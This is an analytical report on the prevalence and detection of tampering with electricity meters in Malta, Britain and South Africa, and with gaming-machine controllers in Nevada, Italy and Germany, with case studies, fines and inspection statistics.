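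The later losses can be used to estimate a maximum for tampering. If customers who tamper use an average amount of electricity, then

highest possible prevalence = apparent losses as a share of supply / share of consumption hidden

Losses were 1.42% in 2019. If tamperers hid 50% to 75% of their consumption, as in Puerto Rico, at most 1.9% to 2.8% of customers could have had tampered meters. The real figure should be lower because billing errors caused some of the losses. The same calculation for 2012 gives a maximum of 12% to 19%, which is too loose to be very useful.

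British figures cover all energy theft and do not separate smart meters from older ones. Ofgem's *Energy regulator steps up action against festive fraud* reports that suppliers confirmed 17,423 thefts in 2021–22. Totals in Ofgem's *State of the Market Energy Retail Highlights January 2026* (2026) suggest that Britain has about 60 million gas and electricity meters, so there was one confirmed theft for roughly every 3,400 meters.

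Estimates suggest that suppliers find only a small part of the electricity stolen. RECCo, the company that manages the rules for Britain's energy suppliers, published an estimate of up to 2,837 GWh stolen a year. If a typical home uses 2,700 kWh a year, that would supply about a million homes, which is sixty times the number of confirmed thefts. There would be far fewer thieves than that if a few businesses stole much of the total, and the estimate is uncertain because it relies heavily on confirmed cases.

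Reports of interference with metering equipment rose by 370% between 2017 and 2021, according to Ofgem's *Open letter on Energy Theft* (2023). Reports can rise because people are more alert to tampering, so tampering itself may not have increased as much.

Changes in the estimated value of stolen energy can also be misleading. RECCo's research in 2022 put stolen gas and electricity at £0.9 billion to £1.4 billion a year, and Ofgem's 2025 estimate was £457 million to £760 million. The estimate fell only because energy prices did, and the estimated amount stolen was the same.

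By September 2025, 70% of Britain's domestic meters were smart. About 8.3% of the more than 40 million smart meters installed, or over three million, were not operating in smart mode. Someone who disables a meter's communications can therefore hide among the many customers whose meters have stopped working as intended.

South Africa's figures include even more kinds of theft. Eskom estimated that it lost 13.9 terawatt-hours, worth about R23 billion, to illegal connections, meter tampering and illegal codes in 2024. According to Businessfront, about 1.7 million South Africans use Eskom's electricity without buying it legitimately. Some of them have illegal connections or use illegal codes, so this is not a count of tampered meters.

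*Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft* (Mawson, September 2026) reported that theft, tampering and the hacked vending system had cost Eskom R6.6 billion. If this figure covers the same things as the earlier one, losses fell by more than 70% in about two years. Eskom's controls on its vending system may have helped, but such a large fall could also reflect a change in how it counts theft. Eskom was also almost 190,000 short of its target for installing smart meters, so many customers still had older meters.

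| Place and date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2009–10 | About 10% of meters checked | Altered meters, sample and selection unknown |
| Malta, 2014 | About 0.4% of smart meters | Known cases of tampering |
| Malta, 2019 | At most 1.9–2.8% of customers | Calculated from theft and billing errors |
| Britain, 2021–22 | About 0.03% of meters | Confirmed gas and electricity thefts of all kinds |
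| South Africa, 2024 | 13.9 terawatt-hours | Illegal connections, tampering and illegal codes |

Only the Puerto Rico figure comes from a check of meters in use, and it is more than fifteen years old. Utilities may have better data that they prefer not to publish. Robert Former, a security engineer at the meter manufacturer Itron, told KrebsOnSecurity that organisations facing such incidents first try to cover them up, hoping nobody else will exploit the weakness. Liston and Weber planned to demonstrate their meter-hacking tools at a security conference in 2012, but withdrew the talk after several vendors and utilities asked them to.

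## How utilities find tampered meters and what they recover

Utilities trace missing electricity to a neighbourhood, then use alarms and consumption records to decide which customers to visit. They prove tampering in far fewer cases than they suspect it. Collecting the money is even harder. In South Africa, Eskom had fined over 100,000 customers by the end of 2024, but only about 15% of the fines had brought in any payment.

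### Energy balance

An energy balance compares the electricity sent into a feeder, a line that supplies a group of customers, with the total on those customers' meters. Suppose a feeder delivers 30,000 kWh in a month, the wires lose 1,500 kWh as heat and the meters report 26,500 kWh. Then

missing energy = 30,000 − 1,500 − 26,500 = 2,000 kWh

If each tampered home hides 240 kWh a month, about eight homes are involved (2,000 / 240 = 8.3).

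Comparing the utility's meter at the head of the feeder with the total from customers' meters works whichever part of a customer's meter someone attacked, because customers cannot normally reach the feeder meter. It would have detected even the changed settings in Puerto Rico. But the utility learns only that electricity is going missing somewhere along the line, not whether one workshop is hiding 2,000 kWh or eight homes are hiding that much between them.

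Real data are much noisier than the example. The utility has to estimate the line losses, so *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) adds a margin of error and infers theft only if

energy delivered > metered energy + line losses + margin

If the wires lose 6% rather than 5%, heat accounts for another 300 kWh of the gap. A mismatch in reading periods can matter even more. The feeder in the example delivers about 1,000 kWh a day, so if its reading covers two more days than the customers' readings do, the entire 2,000 kWh gap could appear without any theft. Smart meters that all record at the same moment mostly solve this problem, but they don't eliminate the other innocent causes that *Electricity Theft Detection using Machine Learning* (2017) lists, such as broken meters, unmetered supplies and billing mistakes.

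According to *Monitoring and Metering*, South African utilities with prepayment meters compared the electricity supplied through a feeder serving perhaps 30 houses with the credit those houses had bought. Prepayment makes this comparison less reliable, because a customer who stocks up on credit then seems to use no electricity for months. Meter readers also lie about when they took their readings. Anderson concludes that the discrepancy gives investigators leads and a check on the bookkeeping, but not much more. The Brazilian utility with the hidden switches had the same experience.

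A meter loaded with an illegal prepayment code still measures correctly, so comparing its readings with the electricity supplied through the feeder does not reveal the fraud. The utility has to compare the readings with the credit it sold. Utilities with smart prepayment meters can make both comparisons, which lets them distinguish illegal codes from bypassed meters. Mawson reports that Eskom now uses data from connected meters to detect illegal codes.

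### Tamper alarms

Many meters can also report interference themselves, for example when somebody opens the cover. *Utility Detects Tampering or Theft at Customer Site* (McGrath, 2006) sets out a process for Southern California Edison to detect tampering this way. To do this, the meter needs a channel back to the utility. British prepayment meters can report tampering attempts if they use smartcards, but not if they use magnetic tickets.

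Published false-alarm rates are hard to find, but they matter because even a low rate can produce more false alarms than true ones when most customers are honest. Suppose a utility has 100,000 meters, of which 1,000 have been tampered with. If alarms go off on 80% of the tampered meters and 2% of the others, the utility gets 800 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so fewer than three in ten alarms are true.

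Poor power supply can make meter alarms hard to interpret. In a trial in Kyrgyzstan, the meters on neighbourhood transformers sent alarms for power cuts and voltage spikes as well as for possible theft, so the total number of alarms depended as much on the state of the grid as on what customers did. *Monitoring and Metering* points out that a burglar can defeat an alarm by making it seem unreliable, and a customer could presumably do the same with a meter's alarm. An alarm on the meter's cover also does not detect someone changing the settings through the optical port.

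### Choosing which customers to visit

Utilities also screen consumption records for patterns that suggest theft. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data*, built a model for State Grid, China's state-owned utility, from the records of 310,786 customers in Zhejiang province. Staff had caught 4,501 of these customers (1.45%) stealing electricity during nearly two years of on-site investigations.

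The model combines each customer's daily consumption with the temperature and the amount of electricity unaccounted for in the local transformer area. A household looks suspicious if it records little use in a heatwave while losses in its area rise. Adding temperature and local losses to the consumption records raised the share of flagged customers who were known thieves from 10% to 23%. Known thieves made up 1.3% of all customers. The model still missed about two-thirds of them.

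In a small field test in August 2019, the model flagged 20 high-risk customers in Hangzhou, and staff confirmed theft by three of them, a hit rate of 15%. None of the models the company used in 2018 had identified a thief in the province. With only 20 visits, though, the long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 38%.

Staff strongly suspected six more of the 20 customers but found no clear evidence. Hu and colleagues think these six had probably restored their meters before the visit. If so, nine of the 20 had been stealing, and the visits proved only three of those cases. The model was also trained on thieves whom inspectors had caught, with everyone else treated as honest. It is therefore likely to be best at finding the sort of theft that inspectors already know how to find, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

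### South Africa's key change

Every prepayment electricity meter in South Africa had to be reset by 24 November 2024. The codes that customers type into their meters contain a time, counted in minutes, and the counter could hold only about 31 years' worth before running out on that date. To reset it, utilities had to give every meter a new cryptographic key, which customers loaded by entering two 20-digit codes. A meter without the new key would reject any credit bought after the deadline. Parliament of South Africa's *COGTA committee concerned about looming deadline* (2024) put the national total at about 12 million meters, of which Eskom managed 6.8 million.

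Eskom could already see from its sales records that roughly two million customers, whom it calls "zero buyers", were buying no electricity. The deadline made it harder for some of them to keep buying nothing.

| Date | Customers buying credit | Zero buyers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the deadline | 5.2 million | At least 2.1 million not yet converted, mainly non-buyers | SAPeople |
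| 24 November 2024 | 5.5 million | 1.7 million | Eskom, 2024 |
| Year to March 2025 | 5.6 million | About 1.3 million | Eskom, 2025 |

The first row comes from SAPeople, a South African news site, which quoted Eskom's head of distribution. The second comes from Eskom (2024), which stated three days after the deadline that around 400,000 zero buyers had become paying customers. In its annual report, Eskom (2025) puts the original number at 2.2 million and says it fell by almost 900,000, which leaves the 1.3 million in the last row.

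The number of zero buyers fell by almost 900,000, but the number of customers buying credit rose by only about 400,000. Eskom doesn't explain what happened to the other half a million. Some may have dropped out of the count because Eskom found that their meters were dead or their homes were empty, or because it cleaned up its records.

The key change has other weaknesses as a natural experiment. It happened everywhere at once, alongside fines, a grace period and heavy publicity, so the 400,000 new buyers reflect the effect of the whole campaign. It also put pressure on only some kinds of thief. Households that depended on illegal codes made with the old key would eventually run out of credit, but those that had bypassed their meters with a wire needed no credit and could ignore the deadline.

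Illegal codes survived the key change. Fraudsters used Eskom's online vending system to generate codes for the new key as well as the old, according to Green Building Africa (2025). The change may still have put the last stolen vending machines out of business, as Anderson had expected.

### Tampered, dead or vacant

Eskom's annual report describes all 2.2 million zero buyers as people who had either tampered with their meters or bought from illegal vendors, which is too sweeping because empty houses and households with broken meters also buy no electricity. allAfrica's *Durban Settlement Electrified After 2020 but Many Meters Never Worked* (2026) reports from a settlement of about 1,500 people where residents said their prepayment meters had stopped after a few months or had never worked. Some of them now use illegal connections. They are stealing electricity but need not have tampered with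 their meters, and they told the reporter that they would rather pay for a legal supply.

Eskom has not published how many of its zero buyers (prepayment customers who buy no electricity) have tampered meters rather than dead meters or vacant properties, so the share of tampered meters can only be estimated within a wide range. Counting all 2.1 million zero buyers as tampering gives a high estimate of 29% of Eskom's 7.25 million prepayment customers. MyBroadband's *Eskom’s R500-million fine frenzy* (2025) reports just over 100,000 fines for electricity theft, which gives a low estimate of about 1.4%. The true share could fall outside this range, because a household that buys a little credit and runs its water heater from a bypass doesn't count as a zero buyer, and some of the fines may be mistaken.

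The energy balance doesn't much narrow the range for how many zero buyers steal electricity. Eskom attributes 14.9 terawatt-hours of losses in the year to March 2025 to theft and billing errors. Spread across 2.2 million zero buyers, that is about 560 kWh a month each, which a household that cooks and heats water with electricity could well use. The losses are therefore large enough for every zero buyer to be stealing, but much of the electricity may have gone to people with illegal connections who never had a meter.

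The earlier figure of 1.7 million illegitimate users matches the number of meters that were buying nothing at the deadline, so it probably counts those meters.

### Fines, amnesties and disconnection

When the Florida utility FPL suspects a customer of tampering, it sends staff to the site, analyses the customer's account and examines the meter at its own testing facility, according to its *Tampering and Energy Theft*. If it finds tampering, it can disconnect the customer immediately and bill for past consumption that the meter failed to record (back-billing). The customer also pays for the investigation and may face felony prosecution.

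Eskom relies mainly on fines, typically R6,052 for a household's first offence and twice that for a second. At Eskom's average price of about R2.20 per kWh, a household that hides 240 kWh a month saves R528 a month, so the first fine cancels out less than a year of savings. After two years of undetected tampering, the household would still be ahead after paying the first fine in full.

Eskom's fines added up to more than R500 million, but customers had paid all or part of only 15% of them. BusinessTech's *Trouble for 2 million prepaid electricity users in South Africa* (2025) estimates that Eskom collected between R90 million and R180 million. That range looks like 15% of the fines' assumed value, which would count every part-payment as a full one, so the true sum is probably lower. Even R180 million is less than 1% of the R23 billion that Eskom estimated it lost to theft in its 2024 financial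 year.

The grace period probably brought in much more than the fines. Eskom gave zero buyers until 13 December 2024 to come forward. It reserved the right to fine people whose meters turned out to be tampered with, although BusinessTech describes the period as an amnesty without fear of penalties. If the 400,000 new customers each bought just 100 kWh a month and kept doing so, they would pay Eskom about R1 billion a year, several times what it collected in fines. It is unclear whether they kept buying. A new key does not make electricity more affordable, and Daily Maverick's *Eskom to get tough on illegal connections with fines and prosecution* (2025) reports that affordability was a prominent reason zero buyers gave for not paying.

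Eskom has threatened prosecution, but it has little capacity to investigate. Mawson reports that in the 2026 financial year it began only 11.61% of its forensic investigations within 60 days, against a target of 80%. Those investigations cover all kinds of wrongdoing, not just meter tampering.

Utilities in South Africa have also cut off many customers at once. After a tip-off, Johannesburg's electricity company, City Power, found tampered prepayment meters in one area, some of them recently installed, and cut off more than 120 homes there. In Tshepisong, where City Power says 97% of some 12,000 customers are not paying legally, it will not switch on newly restored equipment until 80% of customers are buying credit (Selane, 2026, *97% of Tshepisong's 12k electricity customers not paying legally, City Power says*). Eskom cuts power at certain times to areas where bypassed meters and illegal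 connections overload the network.

An energy balance can show that a neighbourhood is stealing electricity, but not which households are responsible, so collective measures suit this kind of evidence. But they are unfair to households that pay. In Tshepisong, perhaps 360 paying households have to wait for the others.

Utilities that accuse individual customers of tampering risk punishing innocent people. *Tshwane residents left in dark over R25 000 tamper claims* (Coetzer, 2026) reports that residents dispute tampering charges of R25,000 and say contractors removed their meters and, in some cases, demanded bribes. One woman reportedly sold her car to pay. If a utility removes a meter without an independent examination, an honest customer has no good way to prove that nobody tampered with it.

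### Whether smart meters reduced theft

The apparent fall of more than 70% in Eskom's losses probably came from a change in how it valued them. The R23 billion for 2024 is the price customers would have paid, while the R6.6 billion for 2026 appears to be the cost of generating the electricity from coal. Eskom's 2025 report used that method to value the 2024 losses at R6.4 billion. The losses rose from 13.9 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 14.9 in 2025. Mining Weekly's *Eskom targets new sources of demand* (2026) quotes Eskom's finance chief as saying that 13 terawatt-hours were stolen in 2026, about 13% below the 2025 peak. This fall, in the first full financial year after the key change, is encouraging, but it may not be due to the new key alone, because smart meters and tighter vending controls arrived at about the same time.

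Malta saw a larger drop, with apparent losses falling by about 90% between 2013 and 2016. But the authorities were also prosecuting customers for tampering, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the new meters alone.

*Smart meters, electricity losses, and reliability* (Meeks, Omuraliev and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with a utility in a small city in Kyrgyzstan. The trial covered 20 neighbourhood transformers serving about 1,600 households. The team randomly assigned ten transformers to have smart meters installed in every house they served, while homes on the other ten kept their old meters. All 20 transformers also had smart meters, so the team could compare the electricity each neighbourhood drew with the amount its households paid for.

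The new meters did not significantly reduce the indicators of theft. Billed consumption rose in winter, but by too little to rule out chance. The supply did improve, with fewer power cuts and voltage fluctuations. The trial covered only twenty transformers and followed them for less than a year, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it is the most direct test available, and it does not support the idea that installing smart meters is enough by itself to reduce theft. The utility could use the meters' data to identify theft, but somebody has to look at the data and act on them.

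Evidence from the United States is more favourable, though it is less specific to theft. Utilities there adopted smart meters at different times between 2007 and 2017, so Meeks, Pless and Wang (2026), in *Can Digitalization Improve Public Services?*, could compare the change in losses at utilities that had installed the meters with the change at those that had not, adjusting for trends already under way. On average, losses fell by 3.8% and annual revenue rose by 0.9%. After three years, losses were down 5.8% and annual revenue was up 1.7%.

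Those are percentages of the losses, not of the electricity supplied. American utilities lose about 5–6% of their electricity, so a 5.8% cut in losses lowers that share by only about 0.3 percentage points. Part of the cut may be unrelated to theft, because old mechanical meters under-record as they slow with age, and better data can also help a utility reduce the heat lost in its wires. The cut came mainly from government-owned utilities.

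*Charging Ahead* (Jack and Smith, 2016) reports another randomised study, in which South African customers moved from monthly bills to prepayment meters. Their electricity use fell by about 13%, and the utility recovered more of the money on time and at lower cost. This is good evidence that prepayment helps with unpaid bills, but poor evidence about tampering, because a customer who bypasses a new meter would also appear to use less.

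In Johannesburg, City Power has paused converting more customers to prepayment while it looks for people who get free electricity through bypassed meters, according to *City Power halts meter rollout over free electricity loophole* (Mawson, 2026).

Eskom could run a much larger test than any of these by comparing the missing energy on each feeder before and after it installed smart meters, since the meters reached different feeders at different times. It does not appear to have published such a comparison. *Eskom smart meters target load-reduction hotspots* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Eskom had installed 517,872 of the meters by October 2026, on overloaded feeders in areas with high levels of theft. Intimidation, safety incidents and work stoppages had affected more than 122,000 planned installations.

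A trial in Ethiopia may provide better evidence on businesses, which often have more to gain from tampering than households do. *Smart meters for firms in Ethiopia* (Demeke, Dobermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,583 firms that was still running in March 2026.

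## Slot machine controllers altered by their operators

In the 1980s, a Nevada company cheated players with at least 500 altered gaming machines and went undetected for more than three years. In Italy, most known cases involve operators who hid takings from the tax authority. Inspectors there seized 5.3% of the machines they checked in 2010, though not all for tampering. Nobody appears to have measured tampering in a random sample of machines in Nevada, in Italy, or in Germany, which requires each machine to be inspected every two years.

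### How regulators check a controller

Before a machine goes into service, a regulator or testing laboratory examines its design and program. Nevada writes its own technical rules, while many other regulators use standards from Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private testing company. GLI-11 covers the machines, and GLI-13 covers the central systems that monitor them. Approval applies only to the program the manufacturer submitted, so the regulator also has to make sure machines in use are running it.

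The first barrier is a physical one, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2016) require a lockable cover over the circuit boards that hold the program and determine the results. The machine must resist forced entry and show evidence of any entry. A new game may clear the warning if the machine logs its latest 35 errors, so routine events on a busy machine could soon push older records out of the log. The revision notes to GLI-11 (GLI, 2018) also require the machine's backup device to be inside a locked logic area. According to GLI, a later version of the standard has separate requirements for the logic area and for the compartments that hold coins and banknotes. This separation is useful because staff collect the money regularly but seldom need to reach the program.

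The second barrier is a digital fingerprint. A hash function reduces a program of any length to a short number, and practically any change to the program produces a different number:

fingerprint = hash(program)

Nevada requires the approved program's fingerprint to be at least 128 bits long, so an altered program has less than one chance in 10^38 of matching it by accident. The machine makes the comparison itself and must refuse to run a program that fails. Someone who replaced the program might also replace the check, so the part that starts the check must be on a read-only chip that inspectors can authenticate.

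Inspectors can also request a fingerprint from outside the machine, through a port. They choose a number, and the machine has to include it in the calculation:

response = hash(program, inspector's number)

An altered machine that stored only the approved fingerprint would give the wrong response, because nobody could know the inspector's number in advance. It could pass if it held a complete copy of the approved program and calculated the response from that. Nevada makes such a copy harder to hide by requiring machines with rewritable memory to search the unused space for unexpected programs and stop play if they find any.

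A full check of one machine may take up to 20 minutes. At that rate, checking 145,000 machines, roughly the number in Nevada around 1990, would take about 48,000 hours, or a year's work for 24 inspectors. Regulators have therefore tried to make checks easier. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* describes an inspection port that lets state agents check a machine without removing the processor board. In Ontario, AGCO requires the central monitoring system to be able to authenticate every machine's software remotely. GLI added program verification to GLI-13 in July 2024 (GLI, 2024).

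A fingerprint covers only the program, so it does not reveal a board added between the controller and the monitoring network. Nevada requires machines to encrypt data on game results and payments, which should make such a board harder to use.

### American Coin

American Coin Machine Company and a sister firm ran 1,106 video poker and keno machines around Las Vegas in the 1980s. At least 500 of them contained a cheating program, according to *License To Steal*, Burbank's book on Nevada's gaming regulation. The program prevented some jackpots when a player bet the maximum number of coins. The Gaming Control Board estimated that the program withheld $10 million to $20 million from players between 1986 and 1989.

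Larry Volk, who wrote the program, exposed the scheme. He told the Board's agents around September 1989 that two of the company's three partners had ordered the program and that he had feared losing his job if he refused. Burbank says the machines were in 93 cocktail lounges and other places, whereas Las Vegas Sun's *Romano contends board didn't reveal evidence* mentions rigged machines at 60 locations. Both could be right if some of the 93 had only unrigged machines.

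A locked compartment would have been little protection, because the company was allowed to open it. Since 1983 its owners had held licences to manufacture and distribute machines as well as operate them, so they could legally build, repair and alter their own. Before the licences were approved, the Board knew that the partners were paying themselves out of the machines' cash and banking the rest. It made them pay salaries by check, and the state's Gaming Commission then approved the licences within minutes.

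Records of play could have exposed the fraud without anyone opening a machine. Suppose a fair machine produces its top jackpot once in 40,000 hands on average and customers play 1,000 hands a day. It should pay about nine top jackpots a year, and the chance of a year with none is about one in 9,000. If the program blocked only half the jackpots, a single machine's results could still look like bad luck. But 500 such machines would pay about 2,300 top jackpots a year instead of 4,600, which is too few to be luck. Someone would have had to collect the figures from the whole route and compare them with the approved odds.

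In 1989 the state revoked the partners' licences and fined them $1 million in total. Two paid $362,500 each and the third paid $275,000, according to the Las Vegas Sun. The fine was only 5–10% of the withheld jackpots, so with no other penalty the scheme would have stayed profitable even if detection had been certain. Losing the licences cost the partners far more, because American Coin, one of Nevada's largest operators of machines in bars and shops, had to close and file for bankruptcy. The third partner later asked for his licence and money back, arguing that the Board had hidden evidence of his innocence. The Board replied that Volk had said only that he did not know whether this partner was aware of the cheating.

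Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges after a gunman shot Volk dead outside his home in October 1990. They had prepared one charge for each rigged machine, potentially hundreds in all. More than seven years later, the gunman confessed that it was a contract killing. The Board had Volk's testimony on video, but prosecutors thought it would not convince a jury. Investigators can use an altered program to prove that a machine cheated, but not to prove who ordered the alteration.

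The Board later ordered tests for cheating devices on all 145,000 machines in the state. The results would show how many had been tampered with in ways the testers could recognise, but no count appears to have been published. American Coin's machines alone were about 0.3% of the total, so the rate of tampering in the late 1980s was at least that high.

Nevada adopted its rule on protective covers in September 1989, at about the time Volk confessed, but it is unclear whether the case influenced the rule. Operators had withheld jackpots long before then. Banning's *Carlin Hotelman Turns Slot Machine Loser When He Violates Gambling Law* describes a bar owner who received a licence in August 1952. Three months later, inspectors found metal "jumpers" on the reels of two of his mechanical machines that stopped the reels from landing on a jackpot.

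### Cheating by players, manufacturers and insiders

American Coin's owners gained from the altered machines, whereas an operator loses money when players cheat and so has a strong reason to help inspectors. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Yo-yos, kickstands and monkey paws* describes tools that players used to make machines pay out money they hadn't won. Nevada's regulators learned how the tools worked and advised casinos on how to stop their use. Convictions for this kind of cheating are not evidence of how many operators alter their machines.

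Manufacturers can also mislead players with a design they supply to every customer. Nevada's Gaming Commission ruled that a feature of Universal's machines misled players about how close they had come to winning. The vote was four to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. These machines would have passed a fingerprint check, because the feature was part of the manufacturer's own program.

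Insiders have also rigged machines, including an employee of Nevada's regulator. In a German case from 2013, reported in the online law journal HRRS, the managing director of a gaming company conspired with a consultant who advised the industry on preventing manipulation. Their programmer built a back door into the machines' software that opened when someone typed in that day's code. The operator's interest in honest machines did not protect it, because its manager was one of the thieves.

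### Machines missing from Italy's network

In the mid-2000s, Italy connected gaming machines in bars, clubs and arcades to a state network that recorded their takings for tax. Ten private companies, known as concession holders, were responsible for the connections. Many of the machines never sent any data. Italy's parliamentary anti-mafia commission described the problem in 2011, drawing on a government inquiry that finished in 2007.

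The inquiry estimated that about 200,000 machines were operating without a connection, roughly as many as were officially active. Declared bets in 2006 came to €15.4 billion, but the finance police estimated the true figure at €43.5 billion. If so, about 65% of the money was undeclared. The anti-mafia commission wrote that two-thirds of the machines were unconnected, but the inquiry's estimate implies about half. The commission may have confused the share of machines with the share of money.

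The state collected €2.07 billion in tax on the declared bets, a rate of about 13.5%. At that rate, the undeclared €28.1 billion would have brought in another €3.8 billion. This figure is rough because it depends on a police estimate, although people in the industry broadly agreed with it.

Some of the missing machines were listed in "virtual warehouses". Operators had registered about 40,000 machines as in storage, where they did not need a connection, but many could have been in use. One concession holder had registered about 27,000 machines at a single public venue in Sicily, all on the same date.

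Leaving a machine off the network is simpler than altering its controller, and it leaves no broken seal. This tactic worked because the machine could take bets without reporting them. The inquiry recommended clearer rules on when a machine must stop working, and technical means to enforce them. It also recommended a reliable register of machines and the destruction of any whose data repeatedly failed to match. The regulator, the state monopolies administration, replied that the inquiry had ignored years of difficult work.

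### Filters and duplicate boards

Some operators falsified the reports of machines that were connected. The anti-mafia commission summarised several investigations by the finance police:

| Operation | Method | What police found |
|---|---|---|
| Casino Royal, March 2009 | Small board hidden in the connector passed on only 20% of bets | 17 altered machines and equipment to make more filters |
| Black Games, April 2009 | Altered machines with cloned boards | Over 1,000 machines, €35 million in takings |
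| Fix Games, May 2009 | Filters, cloned boards and unapproved imported boards | €25 million in bets, over €3 million in unpaid tax |
| Asso di Cuori, November 2009 | Added boards, some switched on remotely | 159 machines and 62 remote controls |
| Las Vegas, reported in 2011 | Chip cut reported takings by an average of 80% | 23 chips and at least 45 machines |

A filter is much like the interruptor that truck drivers used on their tachograph cables. It is on the link between the part that counts and the part that reports, so the approved controller can run its approved program and still appear to have taken much less money than it did. In the Las Vegas case, the machines had valid permits and were connected to the state network, so a check of their paperwork found nothing wrong. The owners of the bars where the machines stood were apparently unaware of the fraud.

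Asso di Cuori ("ace of hearts") also involved amusement machines that were not supposed to pay cash prizes. Fraudsters added a second board that ran a slot machine game, which the bar owner could turn on with a remote control. None of the bets on that game reached the state, and the owner could switch back to the harmless game if an inspector came in.

Since the start of 2009, legal machines in Italy have carried a microchip supplied only by Sogei, the state's computing company. The chip may help identify a genuine machine, but it can't correct figures that somebody altered before they reached the network.

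### What Italian inspections found

In 2010 Italian authorities checked 100,000 of the about 350,000 machines in use. They seized 5,300, recorded 4,439 violations and imposed €14.43 million in penalties. The 5.3% of checked machines that they seized includes those taken for other reasons, such as a missing permit, so inspectors must have found altered electronics in a smaller share. The true share of altered machines could still be higher than 5.3% if inspectors missed many hidden filters.

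The average active machine took €77,000 in declared bets in 2006. An operator who used a filter to hide 80% of that amount would save about €8,300 a year in tax. The average penalty was about €3,250 per violation. With a 29% chance of a check each year, the expected annual penalty was about €930, even if every check exposed the filter. Tampering was therefore profitable for the operator unless other consequences outweighed the difference.

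Those consequences could be severe once police opened a full investigation. In the Las Vegas case the penalties came to almost €2 million. The anti-mafia commission gives the number of machines seized as 45 in one place and 105 in another, so the penalties averaged about €44,000 or €19,000 per machine. The police also pursued the unpaid tax.

To choose which machines to inspect, the finance police and the regulator built a database that compares each machine's average daily takings over three months with the average for its part of Italy. It sorts machines with low takings into three risk bands, the highest for those more than 40% below average. A machine that gets an average amount of play would fall into that band if a filter hid 80% of its bets. But a machine in a busy bar that took twice the average could hide half its bets and look normal. Widespread fraud in an area would also lower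 the average there, so fewer altered machines would be flagged.

Later sweeps counted venues instead of machines:

| Italian checks | Checked | Seized | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100,000 machines | 5,300 machines | 5.3 per 100 machines |
| August 2012 | 2,088 venues | 233 machines | 11 per 100 venues |
| 20–31 May 2025 | 618 venues | 149 machines and other gaming devices | 24 per 100 venues |

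The 2012 figures come from Blitz Quotidiano's *Blitz della Finanza contro centri di scommessa*, which lists tampering with machines among the most common irregularities. Prima Pagina News reports the 2025 figures, from a joint sweep by several police forces and the regulator. The rate per venue doubled between the two, but the 2025 count includes other gaming devices, and police may have been better at choosing which venues to inspect.

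Finance police still find altered machines. In June 2024 the customs and monopolies agency, ADM, announced that inspectors had seized three machines containing an irregular board from a bar south of Salerno. The penalties from that round of inspections totaled €60,000. If they were all for those three machines, the penalty was €20,000 per machine, about six times the average penalty in 2010.

National totals for altered machines are hard to find. An Alta Rezia News (2026) summary of the finance police's work lists 97 clandestine betting points, 553 people reported for gambling offences and 50 blocked websites, but gives no figure for altered machines.

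Monitoring data from the machines have also made it easier to enforce limits on operating hours, which operators can break without altering a machine. Some towns in the province of Varese set such limits. According to Saronno News' *Slot fuori orario, 16 gestori sanzionati dalla Guardia di Finanza* (2025), police used monitoring software to identify machines running outside the permitted hours and fined 16 operators, who paid at once.

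An operator can also keep the gaming tax owed without altering the machine's reports. The Corte di Cassazione's *Sent. Sez. U Num. 6087 Anno 2021* (2021) concerns a man whose company managed machines for a concession holder. An appeal court had upheld his conviction for embezzling about €400,000 of gaming tax. The evasion was procedural, and no improvement to the controller would have prevented it.

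### The €98 billion claim

Italy also tried to make the concession holders pay for the missing connections. Their contracts set a penalty of €50 for every hour that a machine was off the network. Gaming Intelligence's *Lottomatica & Snai to appeal Italian VLT court ruling* puts the first claim against the ten companies at €98 billion. If all of that was for lost connections, it would equal about 13 months offline for each of 200,000 machines, which is plausible for a network that started in 2004.

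No gambling company could have paid such a sum. In March 2008 the companies signed a new contract that cut the hourly penalty from €50 to five cents. Blitz Quotidiano's *Giochi, penali new slot, 70 mln euro di multe a concessionari* reports that this brought the penalties for 2004–07 down to about €70 million. Prosecutors at the Court of Auditors, which tries cases over losses of public money, still asked for more than €90 billion, with €2.7 billion or about €800 million as alternatives.

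| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| First claim | €98 billion |
| Penalties at the rate agreed in 2008 | About €70 million |
| Judgment, February 2012 | €2.5 billion |
| Expected from settlements, 2013 | €618.5 million |

The court ordered the ten companies to pay €2.5 billion. It also held officials at the regulator partly responsible for the failure to enforce the connections. According to Blitz Quotidiano, it ordered the regulator's former director general to pay €6 million and its director of games just over €2.5 million.

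The companies could appeal, and in 2013 the government offered to let them settle for at least 25% of the damages. Blitz Quotidiano's *Imu, maxi penali slot da pagare entro 15/11* reports that the government expected to raise €618.5 million. Lottomatica, Sisal and Snai settled for 30%, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Slot-machine. Corallo di Bplus offre il 10% degli 845 mln di multa*. Bplus, the largest owner of machines, offered only 10% of its €845 million penalty. It is unclear how much all ten companies eventually paid.

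Even the full €618.5 million would have been 0.6% of the first claim, or about two months of the tax Italy may have lost in 2006. The original penalty was too large for the state to realistically collect. A smaller penalty charged every month from 2004 would probably have given the companies a stronger reason to connect their machines.

### Germany's approvals and inspections

Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, approves each type of gaming machine used in bars and arcades. An independent inspector must examine each machine after two years if it is to stay in use. According to IHK, the chamber of commerce, which appoints many of the inspectors, they check whether the machine matches its approved type and is likely to remain compliant for another two years. They then attach a sticker.

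The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie's *Bericht zur Evaluierung der Fünften Novelle der Spielverordnung* (2010), a government review of the rules, counted 52 appointed experts and three inspection bodies for roughly 212,000 machines. It found that most machines had the required papers and stickers, but warned that comparing labels was no longer enough because two types of machine can have identical hardware and differ only in their software. An inspector therefore has to check the software as well.

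The review reports only a few known cases in which operators gained from manipulation. In some, skilled criminals had changed internal settings to lower the payout slightly. In two others, they generated artificial wins, which let operators report less money in the cash box. Tens of thousands of machines ran the same vulnerable software, and PTB considered the risk of further manipulation high. PTB declared the old versions invalid from a set date, and the manufacturers had to update the machines on site.

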